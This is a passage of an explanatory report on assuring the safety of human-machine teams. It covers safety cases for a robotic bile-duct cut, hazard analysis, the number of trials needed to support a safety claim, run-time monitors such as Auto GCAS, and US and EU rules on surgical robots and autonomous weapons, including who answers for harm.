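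One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit an embankment. No part had to break for this to happen, and the pilots' action would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had deployed.

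### A safety case for one cut

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The invented example below covers the step in a gallbladder removal where a robot cuts the cystic duct, the tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Clips already close the duct on both sides of the cut. A surgeon supervises the robot and must approve the cut. Researchers have tested similar cuts on pig tissue.

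A safety case starts with a claim. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) gives an example for a hypothetical robot in a nuclear storage pond, where the main claim is that the robot is "adequately safe". It sorts the hazards into four groups: radiological, conventional, physical and cyber security. For cutting the duct, the claim could be that the surgeon and robot together seriously injure fewer than one patient in 1,000. Whoever sets that figure should compare it with the rate of serious injury to patients when surgeons make the same cut by hand.

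The claim holds only under stated operating conditions:

- The patient is an adult having a planned operation, without severe inflammation.
- The surgeon has fully exposed the duct and the neighbouring artery.
- The camera view is clear, and nothing is bleeding.
- The robot model and software version are the ones that the evidence covers.
- The surgeon has trained with the robot and can finish the operation without it.

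Narrow conditions make the safety claim easier to support but exclude more patients. Someone must check that the conditions are met at the start of each operation, or the team may operate on patients the safety case doesn't cover.

The next part lists the hazards, with a safeguard and the evidence for each:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cuts the main bile duct | The surgeon identifies the duct before approving | Trials in which surgeons receive some wrong proposals | Unusual anatomy may mislead both surgeon and software |
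| The robot cuts outside the clips, and bile leaks | The software must detect a clip on each side of the blades | Measured cuts on animal tissue | Blood or smoke may hide a clip |
| The tissue moves after the surgeon approves | The approval expires after two seconds | Cuts on moving tissue | Living tissue may move differently |
| The surgeon presses stop too late | The robot moves slowly near the duct | Reaction times over long sessions | Attention may decline over months of use |

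*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the first hazard. It describes three kinds of program trained to cut a clipped duct or artery with a da Vinci research robot. Each program made 20 attempts on an artificial gallbladder, 20 on ordinary pig gallbladders outside the body, and 20 on pig gallbladders where the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully exposed.

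Adding videos of real surgery to the training data raised the average success rate on ordinary pig gallbladders by 41.7 percentage points, so the programs trained only on the artificial gallbladder cannot have averaged more than 58.3% on real tissue. Some of those programs approached the wrong tube. Chen and colleagues say that even with the videos, success rates on tissue have considerable room for improvement. These results are unfavourable to the claim of one injury in 1,000.

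They also cover only the robot's half of the team. The experimenters stopped any attempt that looked likely to damage tissue and counted it as a failure. This measures the robot fairly, but it does not show how often a surgeon with other things to attend to would stop it in time. The nuclear example contains placeholders where documents for its hypothetical robot do not exist. A surgical team should likewise mark the surgeon's detection rate as missing until someone has measured it.

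A robot's manufacturer usually wants the safety case to succeed, so it can easily collect supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute the safety case, for example by looking for a patient who meets every operating condition but whom the robot would still injure.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop where regulators and assurance bodies discussed whether an autonomous robot needs a different kind of safety case from a human-operated system. The safety case for a supervised robot must also show that the supervisor can detect the robot's errors and correct them in time.

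### Finding hazards in the exchanges

An engineer who lists hazards from experience may overlook those that arise between person and machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a more systematic search. They describe the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, orient (make sense of what they observed), decide and act, possibly at very different speeds. The analysis has five steps:

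1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and in what order.
2. Mark every point where an action by one of them becomes something the other observes.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each of these points.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards through the diagram and its effects forwards.

For a machine that gives a person information, one general list covers the person's intentions. The person may use the information as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Another list covers the machine's output. It includes whether the output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always produces the same output, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. It also includes whether the machine accounts for uncertainty and reports it, and whether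 its performance falls gradually or suddenly at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with imaginary air traffic control software that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. They trace this failure back to possible causes and find that the software may be working with unfamiliar data, or that small changes in the input may keep changing the recommended order. They also trace it forward to its consequences. The controller loses time and, after several such experiences, may ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it. Because the software is imaginary, the example explains the method but is not evidence that the method finds hazards in practice.

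Applied to the duct, the method draws attention to the moment when the software displays its proposed cutting line. If small movements of the tissue make the line jump between two tubes, the surgeon may approve a cut on one tube just as the line moves to the other. The designer could prevent this by having the software freeze the line before it asks for approval. But the tissue can then move beneath the frozen line, so the approval in the safety case expires after two seconds.

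System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, begins with the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally asks why that might happen.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller can give it in the wrong context, fail to give it when needed, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or not long enough. In the 2003 Patriot accident that Hawley describes, the order to bring the launchers to ready was unsafe because the batteries were still in automatic mode. An analyst who had asked in which contexts that order would be dangerous might have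 found the problem before the war, although this is easier to say with hindsight.

The two methods complement each other. STPA can cover maintenance, management and several controllers at once, while Larwood and colleagues' questions about the machine's output focus on problems typical of AI, such as unstable recommendations. They intend their method to supplement established ones, and it has no fixed procedure for tracing effects. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

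*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to commands that are unsafe only in combination. It covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has used a related extension with real operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day course in which people learned to manage up to three drones. The trainees alternated between assigning the drones' tasks and looking after launches, landings and batteries. When they switched roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion.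 Alerts also came so often that trainees missed some. Stensrud and colleagues recommend showing more clearly who has authority and filtering the alerts. They observed these problems during training, which is stronger evidence than an imaginary example, but they did not measure whether the recommended changes made the drones safer.

### What a run of successes proves

Hazard analysis can identify a dangerous exchange but not how often it will cause harm. For that, engineers need trials. If a team fails at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

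upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Kim and colleagues succeeded in all eight attempts on pig gallbladders. With n = 8, the 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31, so the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The true rate may be far lower, but eight trials are too few to show it.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
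| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700. A laboratory that tested ten gallbladders every working day would need 300 working days to complete 3,000 trials.

Testing the robot and the surgeons separately takes fewer trials, but combining the results assumes that surgeons are as alert to rare errors as to frequent ones, and that anatomy that causes software errors does not also confuse surgeons. The calculation at the start of this section went wrong because it made the same assumptions. For example, if the robot makes no errors in 150 trials, its error rate is probably below 2%. If surgeons reject all of 300 deliberately wrong proposals, they probably miss fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives one injury in 5,000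 after only 450 trials, but the true rate could be higher if either assumption is false.

The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same team. If the manufacturer changes the software twice during 3,000 trials, each version may have only 1,000 trials behind it, which gives a limit of 0.30%. Earlier evidence may still apply after a small change, but someone has to argue why. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* warns that the behaviour of software that learns during use may change so much that earlier tests no longer apply. Repeating the tests continually would help, but it is expensive. A manufacturer could instead freeze the software between tested releases, though the software would then improve more slowly.

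The operators may change as well. Running 3,000 trials with the same ten surgeons tests the robot on many gallbladders but tests the attention of only ten people. A less experienced surgeon, or one of the ten after a year of routine use, may miss errors that the ten caught during the trials.

Conditions also vary, and an average can hide poor performance in some of them. Brookings gives the example of a machine that is 90% accurate overall but always fails in poor visibility. This would happen if a tenth of the tests took place in fog and the machine passed all the others. An operator who knew only the average would rely on it in fog. If 1% of patients have a rare arrangement of ducts, 3,000 operations would include about 30 of them. Even with no failures among those 30, the upper limit on the failure rate for such patients is 9.5%.

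### Run-time assurance

Engineers can rely less on such large numbers of trials by adding a small program that prevents the worst outcomes. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a complex controller operates the robot while a simple monitor checks a few measurements. If any of these approaches a limit, the monitor switches to a simple backup action. Engineers still have to show that the monitor, its sensors and the backup work, but this is much easier than showing that the complex controller never makes a dangerous mistake.

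Fighter aircraft already have a system of this kind. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls it up. Here the complex controller is usually the pilot. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the recovery.

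Timing is the difficult part of the design. Suppose a jet in a dive loses 100 m of height every second and needs another 140 m to pull out. The monitor has to act before the jet drops to 140 m above the ground, with some margin for map errors. If it acted at 600 m, it would interrupt many deliberate low passes, and pilots would want to switch it off. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it.

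Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits an automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. Both organisations helped to create the system, and some of the pilots might have avoided a crash without it. But one pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered alone, so that case is strong evidence that the system can save a life.

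#### What could play this part in soft tissue?

Auto GCAS benefits because the ground does not move, a map of it exists before take-off, and the recovery manoeuvre nearly always takes the aircraft away from danger. Some bone-cutting tools have similar advantages. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) describes the Precision Freehand Sculptor, a handheld cutter whose rotating blade retracts near prohibited regions, which is the closest surgical equivalent of an aircraft pulling up.

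The right backup action is much less clear in soft tissue. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a formally verified safety system that stops an inspection robot when it comes too close to an obstacle, but warns that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may be in a hazardous place. The same problem arises inside a patient. While open scissors are approaching the duct, the robot can usually withdraw them. Once the blades have partly closed on tissue, pulling back could tear it, so the robot should open them first. An instrument pressing on a torn vessel has to stay where it is.

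The monitor must therefore track the phase of the operation, but recognising the phase from video is the kind of complex task a simple monitor is supposed to avoid. It could instead rely on a surgeon's keypress, as the robot in the rabbit operations did, but it would select the wrong backup action if the surgeon pressed the key too early.

The monitor also needs its own way of detecting danger. If the monitor and the controller use the same program to identify ducts, one error in that program can mislead both. Surgeons sometimes inject a dye that makes bile ducts glow under near-infrared light, and the monitor could use that image as a separate check. The dye does not always show a duct clearly through inflamed or fatty tissue, so the absence of a glow would not prove that it is safe to cut.

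A simpler monitor could be built sooner. It could limit the instrument's speed and force and keep the scissors open unless the surgeon has approved a cut within the last two seconds. This would prevent an unapproved cut but not an approved cut in the wrong place. The monitor can also create hazards by taking over too early, too late or in the wrong context, so an analyst has to examine a takeover like any other command.

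### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulators let engineers run thousands of trials without risk, but a robot can do well in a simulator by learning features that don't exist in reality. Plastic and foam models cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues also trained programs to pick up a surgical needle. Doubling the number of demonstrations on an artificial suture pad, from 500 to 1,000, slightly improved performance on the pad but worsened it on animal tissue, a decline that tests on the pad alone would have missed.

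People also behave differently in simulators. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the real aircraft. Pilots braked harder and longer than necessary because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Testing the pedals or the pilots separately would not have explained the damage.

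The Norwegian drone course uses the same operator interface in the simulator and in live flight, which removes one difference between them. But Stensrud and colleagues note that the simulator lacks genuine time pressure, social and emotional stress, and difficult surroundings, which limits how far the skills transfer. Strong gusts cut short one of the two live sessions they describe.

Engineers should therefore check a simulator's predictions against real trials before relying on it. If it predicts two failures in 100 attempts on tissue and ten occur, another thousand successes in simulation are weak evidence of safety. The guidewire program, which did far better in simulation than in the physical model, would have failed such a check. Combat simulations are harder to check this way because an exercise cannot fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive the robot.

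### Testing the surgeon's ability to check the robot

Human-factors testing examines whether the intended users can operate a device safely in realistic conditions. For the duct, experimenters should recruit surgeons with different levels of experience, including some who have never met the developers. The surgeons should supervise the robot while dealing with ordinary interruptions. Experimenters should insert some wrong proposals without warning and count both the errors that surgeons miss and the correct cuts that they stop. If 15 surgeons each reject one wrong proposal, the upper limit on their miss rate is still 18%, so a small test is more useful for finding flaws in the display than for measuring safety.

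In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how surgeons can verify what these robots do. The review groups the checks by whether they cover what the robot senses, what it plans or how it moves.

A surgeon's approval should not count as a perfect safeguard. In spine surgery, for example, software has to align X-ray images with a three-dimensional scan. In a study by Cho and colleagues, people could tell larger alignment errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably. An automated check by other researchers failed in more than 6% of cases. Researchers are now trying to show surgeons where in the surgical field the alignment is trustworthy, so that they know where to look more carefully.

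Cho and colleagues want planning software to explain its recommendations and report its uncertainty. Surgeons now usually have to turn an AI recommendation into a robot command themselves, which slows the work but gives them a chance to catch a mistake. Surgeons could also preview the robot's movements on a virtual copy of the patient. The robot could hand back control when its confidence falls. A version of this approach on the STAR robot reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control.

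Confidence-based control has the same weakness as blending, because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. Cho and colleagues propose passing uncertainty from one part of the system to the next, so that a poor alignment would automatically slow the robot and lower confidence in its plan. This is a good safeguard, but only against uncertainty that the software detects. They also call for tests under realistic surgical conditions, because people behave differently when they feel something is at stake.

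### Staged release and monitoring in use

Some problems will appear only in use, however careful the tests are. Releasing a robot in stages limits how many people those problems can affect. A hospital might first let the robot propose cuts that surgeons make themselves, which would show how often the proposals are wrong. A few trained surgeons could then supervise the robot as it makes cuts, and the programme would stop after an agreed number of injuries or near misses.

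The results of all stages can validly be added together only if the team stays the same. A hundred operations in which the surgeon did the cutting provide no direct evidence about how well the surgeon supervises a robot. More of the earlier evidence still applies when the same procedure expands from one hospital to five than when the robot is given more authority.

Serious injuries are too rare to give an early warning, so hospitals should also record how often surgeons stop the robot and how long they look at each of its proposals before approving it. If the typical time falls from eight seconds to one, surgeons may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. Occasionally inserting a wrong proposal in a simulator would help show which is happening. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

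Armed forces can introduce a system in stages, starting with uses where an error would do the least harm. An uncrewed jet could scout before it carries weapons, and a pilot could direct one jet before directing two. Success at an early stage would still be weak evidence of how the team would perform in combat. Military units therefore need a way to report near misses in operations to the people who maintain the safety case, even when the details are secret.

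### Do military safety standards cover advanced autonomy?

The US military's main standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E. Engineers use it to identify hazards, rate their severity and likelihood, and reduce the risks or have someone with the right authority accept them. *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that such methods are inadequate for human-machine teams with advanced autonomy. It describes the safety assessment of autonomous systems as an open problem for basic research. It also states that no current method connects the properties a whole team should always have with software requirements that engineers can verify.

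The standard does address autonomous software. It classifies software by how much control it has over hazards, and calls for more rigorous development and testing where that control is greater. It also lets engineers choose their techniques, so they can use STPA and its extensions to look for unsafe exchanges. But rigorous development does not establish how a learned program will behave in unfamiliar conditions, or whether its operator will notice a mistake.

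The claim that no method connects team properties with verifiable requirements is also somewhat too broad. The robot in *Safe-ROS* has a verified function that enforces one requirement, stopping near an obstacle. *Safe-ROS* does not claim to guarantee the safety of the whole system, though, and its requirement concerns a distance that a sensor can measure. A requirement such as "the pilot understands what the jet will do next" is much harder to turn into something a program can check. CRUSER's argument is therefore strongest for the human part of the team.

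CRUSER hopes that its work will improve the next version of the standard, MIL-STD-882F. People proposing research have a reason to emphasise unsolved problems, but others outside the armed forces also see a need for more research. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) write in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that ensuring the safety of new ways of dividing control in electric aircraft requires relevant and reproducible research. A revised standard could require developers to test the operator and machine together and to repeat those tests after major changes, but researchers would still need to measure how well operators detect rare errors.

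## What do the rules require, and who answers for harm?

Regulators approve surgical robots, and hospitals decide which surgeons may use them. Armed forces approve their own weapons and decide who may operate them. Few rules in either field require evidence that the person and the machine work safely together, so when someone is hurt, courts and inquiries have to divide responsibility among people who each approved only the machine or only the operator.

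### Selling a surgical robot in the United States

Most surgical robots reach American hospitals through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a similar device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new robot is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the evidence shows that the new robot is as safe and effective as the predicate. That evidence can come from laboratory and animal tests, and the FDA does not always ask for a clinical trial.

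A cleared robot can then serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up. Suppose one robot holds a guide for the surgeon's drill, a second stops the drill at a boundary, and a third moves the drill itself. Each manufacturer compares its robot only with the previous one. The FDA can reject a comparison by deciding that a robot that starts a cut raises a different question from one that limits a cut. But substantial equivalence does not depend on the robot's level of autonomy, and nobody has to show how much the surgeon's job has changed since the first robot.

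A robot with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate. The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, entered the market this way in 2017. A De Novo decision creates a new type of device with its own required tests and labelling. Later robots can then use the first as their predicate. For the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval, the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually in a clinical trial.

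Each significant change to cleared software would normally need a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA agree to some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. For example, under an agreed plan, a manufacturer could retrain software that recognises clips on a bile duct and release the new version without further FDA review, provided it finds more clips than the old one in a fixed set of images.

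Such a plan saves time, but software tests do not show whether surgeons will check the new version as carefully as the old one. A manufacturer could write the plan to include a trial with surgeons whenever a change affects what they check.

### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. An independent company or institute called a notified body examines the manufacturer's technical documents and quality system. The manufacturer must also evaluate clinical evidence, reduce risks from errors in use, and keep collecting data after the robot goes on sale.

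The EU's AI Act adds duties for robots that contain AI. It treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. These duties do not apply to teleoperated robots without AI, or to robots whose software only follows rules that people wrote. Two robots that do the same job could therefore face different requirements.

The Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Manufacturers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. The hospital must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

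These are the right abilities to require, but the duty sets no reaction time. A robot with a stop button might seem to comply even if it can reach a blood vessel before anyone could press the button. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to reject that design, but only if someone has measured how quickly surgeons respond.

The AI Act's oversight duty for AI in medical devices was due to apply in August 2027. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for surgery may still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the device rules that would stop the Act's high-risk duties from applying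 to medical devices directly.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover the software on an uncrewed fighter, but it still covers a surgical robot sold to both civilian and army hospitals.

### Does any rule test the team?

The international standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, covers "basic safety" and "essential performance". Basic safety means the equipment does not create unacceptable physical hazards, such as electric shock or crushing by the robot's arm. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk, such as holding an instrument still. The standard also covers robots that work with other equipment. It is a standard for machines, and a robot can meet it without anyone measuring how often surgeons catch its mistakes.

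Human-factors rules come closer to requiring a test of the team. A separate standard, IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to study foreseeable errors in use and to evaluate the finished interface with users. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users in the final test. These groups could include bedside assistants and nurses as well as surgeons. The test can expose a confusing alarm or an awkward emergency release, but it is too small to measure how often surgeons miss rare errors.

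The FDA does not license surgeons or regulate their training in general. Hospitals decide who may operate with a robot, often after a course and some supervised cases. Nobody has to compare the manufacturer's test results with the hospital's training records to check whether the local team matches the one the manufacturer tested.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons is based on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An uncrewed jet that flies itself but fires only at targets an operator has chosen would be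 semi-autonomous.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. Someone could exercise that judgment earlier, by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. This flexibility is deliberate, because a commander defending a ship against missiles has less time than one planning a strike. But it also means two commanders could use the same weapon differently and both claim to comply.

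The directive also requires developers to test the weapon and its software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, display the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

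Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories from this review, including supervised systems that protect a crewed base or ship from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis do this kind of work, so the best-documented accidents involve a use that the extra review need not cover, although the testing rules still apply. The exemption makes sense for avoiding delays to missile defences, but it does little to protect friendly aircraft nearby.

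#### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no update appears to be public, so the directive's 2023 text remains the best guide to what the department requires.

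*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need updating but not replacing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending them to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate aircraft delivers the weapon. This would close a gap in the current definitions. If a program picks 50 targets and a pilot has a few seconds to accept each, the aircraft may count as semi-autonomous even though the program made most of the decision.

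The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to spell out what human judgment requires. Its draft defence bill, approved in June, would require a system to allow supervision, intervention, termination and manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both the records and the repository would be very useful to investigators. But the draft is not binding unless Congress enacts it, and the Pentagon office that would check the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

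Military doctrine is moving in the other direction. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply is compatible with the doctrine because it describes only current practice. Monitoring actions that AI initiates would still be a much weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve them.

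British policy uses different words for a similar idea. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can include setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so a person does not have to watch it in real time. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use, including accountability, traceability and governability, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Member states apply these principles through their own procedures, and the alliance has not agreed on a test that every weapon must pass.

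### The UN talks

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so attackers who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. States disagree about whether the weapons need additional rules and whether those rules should be binding.

Governments have discussed regulating autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules.

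The proposal failed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nakamitsu is right that the talks had never before had a mandate to produce an instrument,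 but governments that oppose binding rules have not yet conceded anything.

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would be easier to check in a weapon's design than a ban on unpredictability, which would require states to agree on how much unpredictability is too much, and in which surroundings.

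### Who answers for an injured patient?

An American case shows how courts can divide responsibility for harm in surgery. In 2008 a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, advised against choosing obese patients for early cases, and Taylor was obese. He suffered serious complications, and after his death his widow pursued a claim against the company.

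The surgeon's responsibility in such a case depends on what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done. The surgeon chooses the patient and decides when to stop using the robot. The hospital can be responsible for letting an insufficiently trained surgeon use the robot, and sometimes for the acts of its employees.

Manufacturers of medical products have usually met their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State decided that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which bought the robot and decided who could operate it. The court recognised that a warning about training has to reach whoever controls access to the machine. It ordered a new trial because the first jury had not been instructed on the duty to warn the hospital, but it did not find that the robot was defective.

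How the FDA reviewed a device affects which claims an injured patient can bring against its manufacturer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients pursue state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims for devices with premarket approval, because the FDA had examined their safety directly. A patient injured by a robot with 510(k) clearance, which involves a less thorough review, may therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer. Patients can rarely sue the FDA itself, because US law generally protects officials' judgments about policy and risk.

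If the robot had proposed the cut and the surgeon had approved it, these rules would still apply, but the patient's case would be harder to prove. Taylor's lawyers could ask what the surgeon knew and did. With an AI-guided cut, a patient would also need records of the software version, the image it processed and the line it displayed, and perhaps only the manufacturer would have them.

A new EU directive on product liability addresses part of this problem. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient does not have to prove that anybody was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer also remains liable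 for defects introduced by its own updates.

### Who answers for a mistaken missile launch?

The same chain leads to a different result in war. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis system, as the Gettysburg later did. Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the launch.

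A court-martial or a war-crimes court could punish an operator or captain who knowingly attacked civilians. An honest mistake, even a serious one, is much harder to prosecute because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The Navy punished neither the captain nor his crew. More senior commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, about subordinates' crimes and failed to act, but that rule does not apply when there was no crime.

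Relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. US law bars suits against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court would not let the relatives avoid this bar by suing the contractors. American service members also generally cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service, so the family of the pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003 would have had little chance of winning a suit against it.

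Contractors have a further defence even outside combat. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. The June 2026 memorandum may shift responsibility further towards the state. It requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without federal approval. This protects troops from losing a system during a mission, but a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off itself.

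Under international law, a state is still responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, whether or not it can identify a guilty individual. In 1996, nearly eight years after Flight 655 was shot down, the United States agreed to pay about $62 million to the families of the Iranian victims. No court had ordered the payment, and the United States did not admit legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

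Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument is that we should blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns or adapts may do something that neither its programmer nor its operator could predict or prevent. Blaming either person would then be unfair, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war would be unethical, because respect for the people killed requires that someone be answerable for their deaths.

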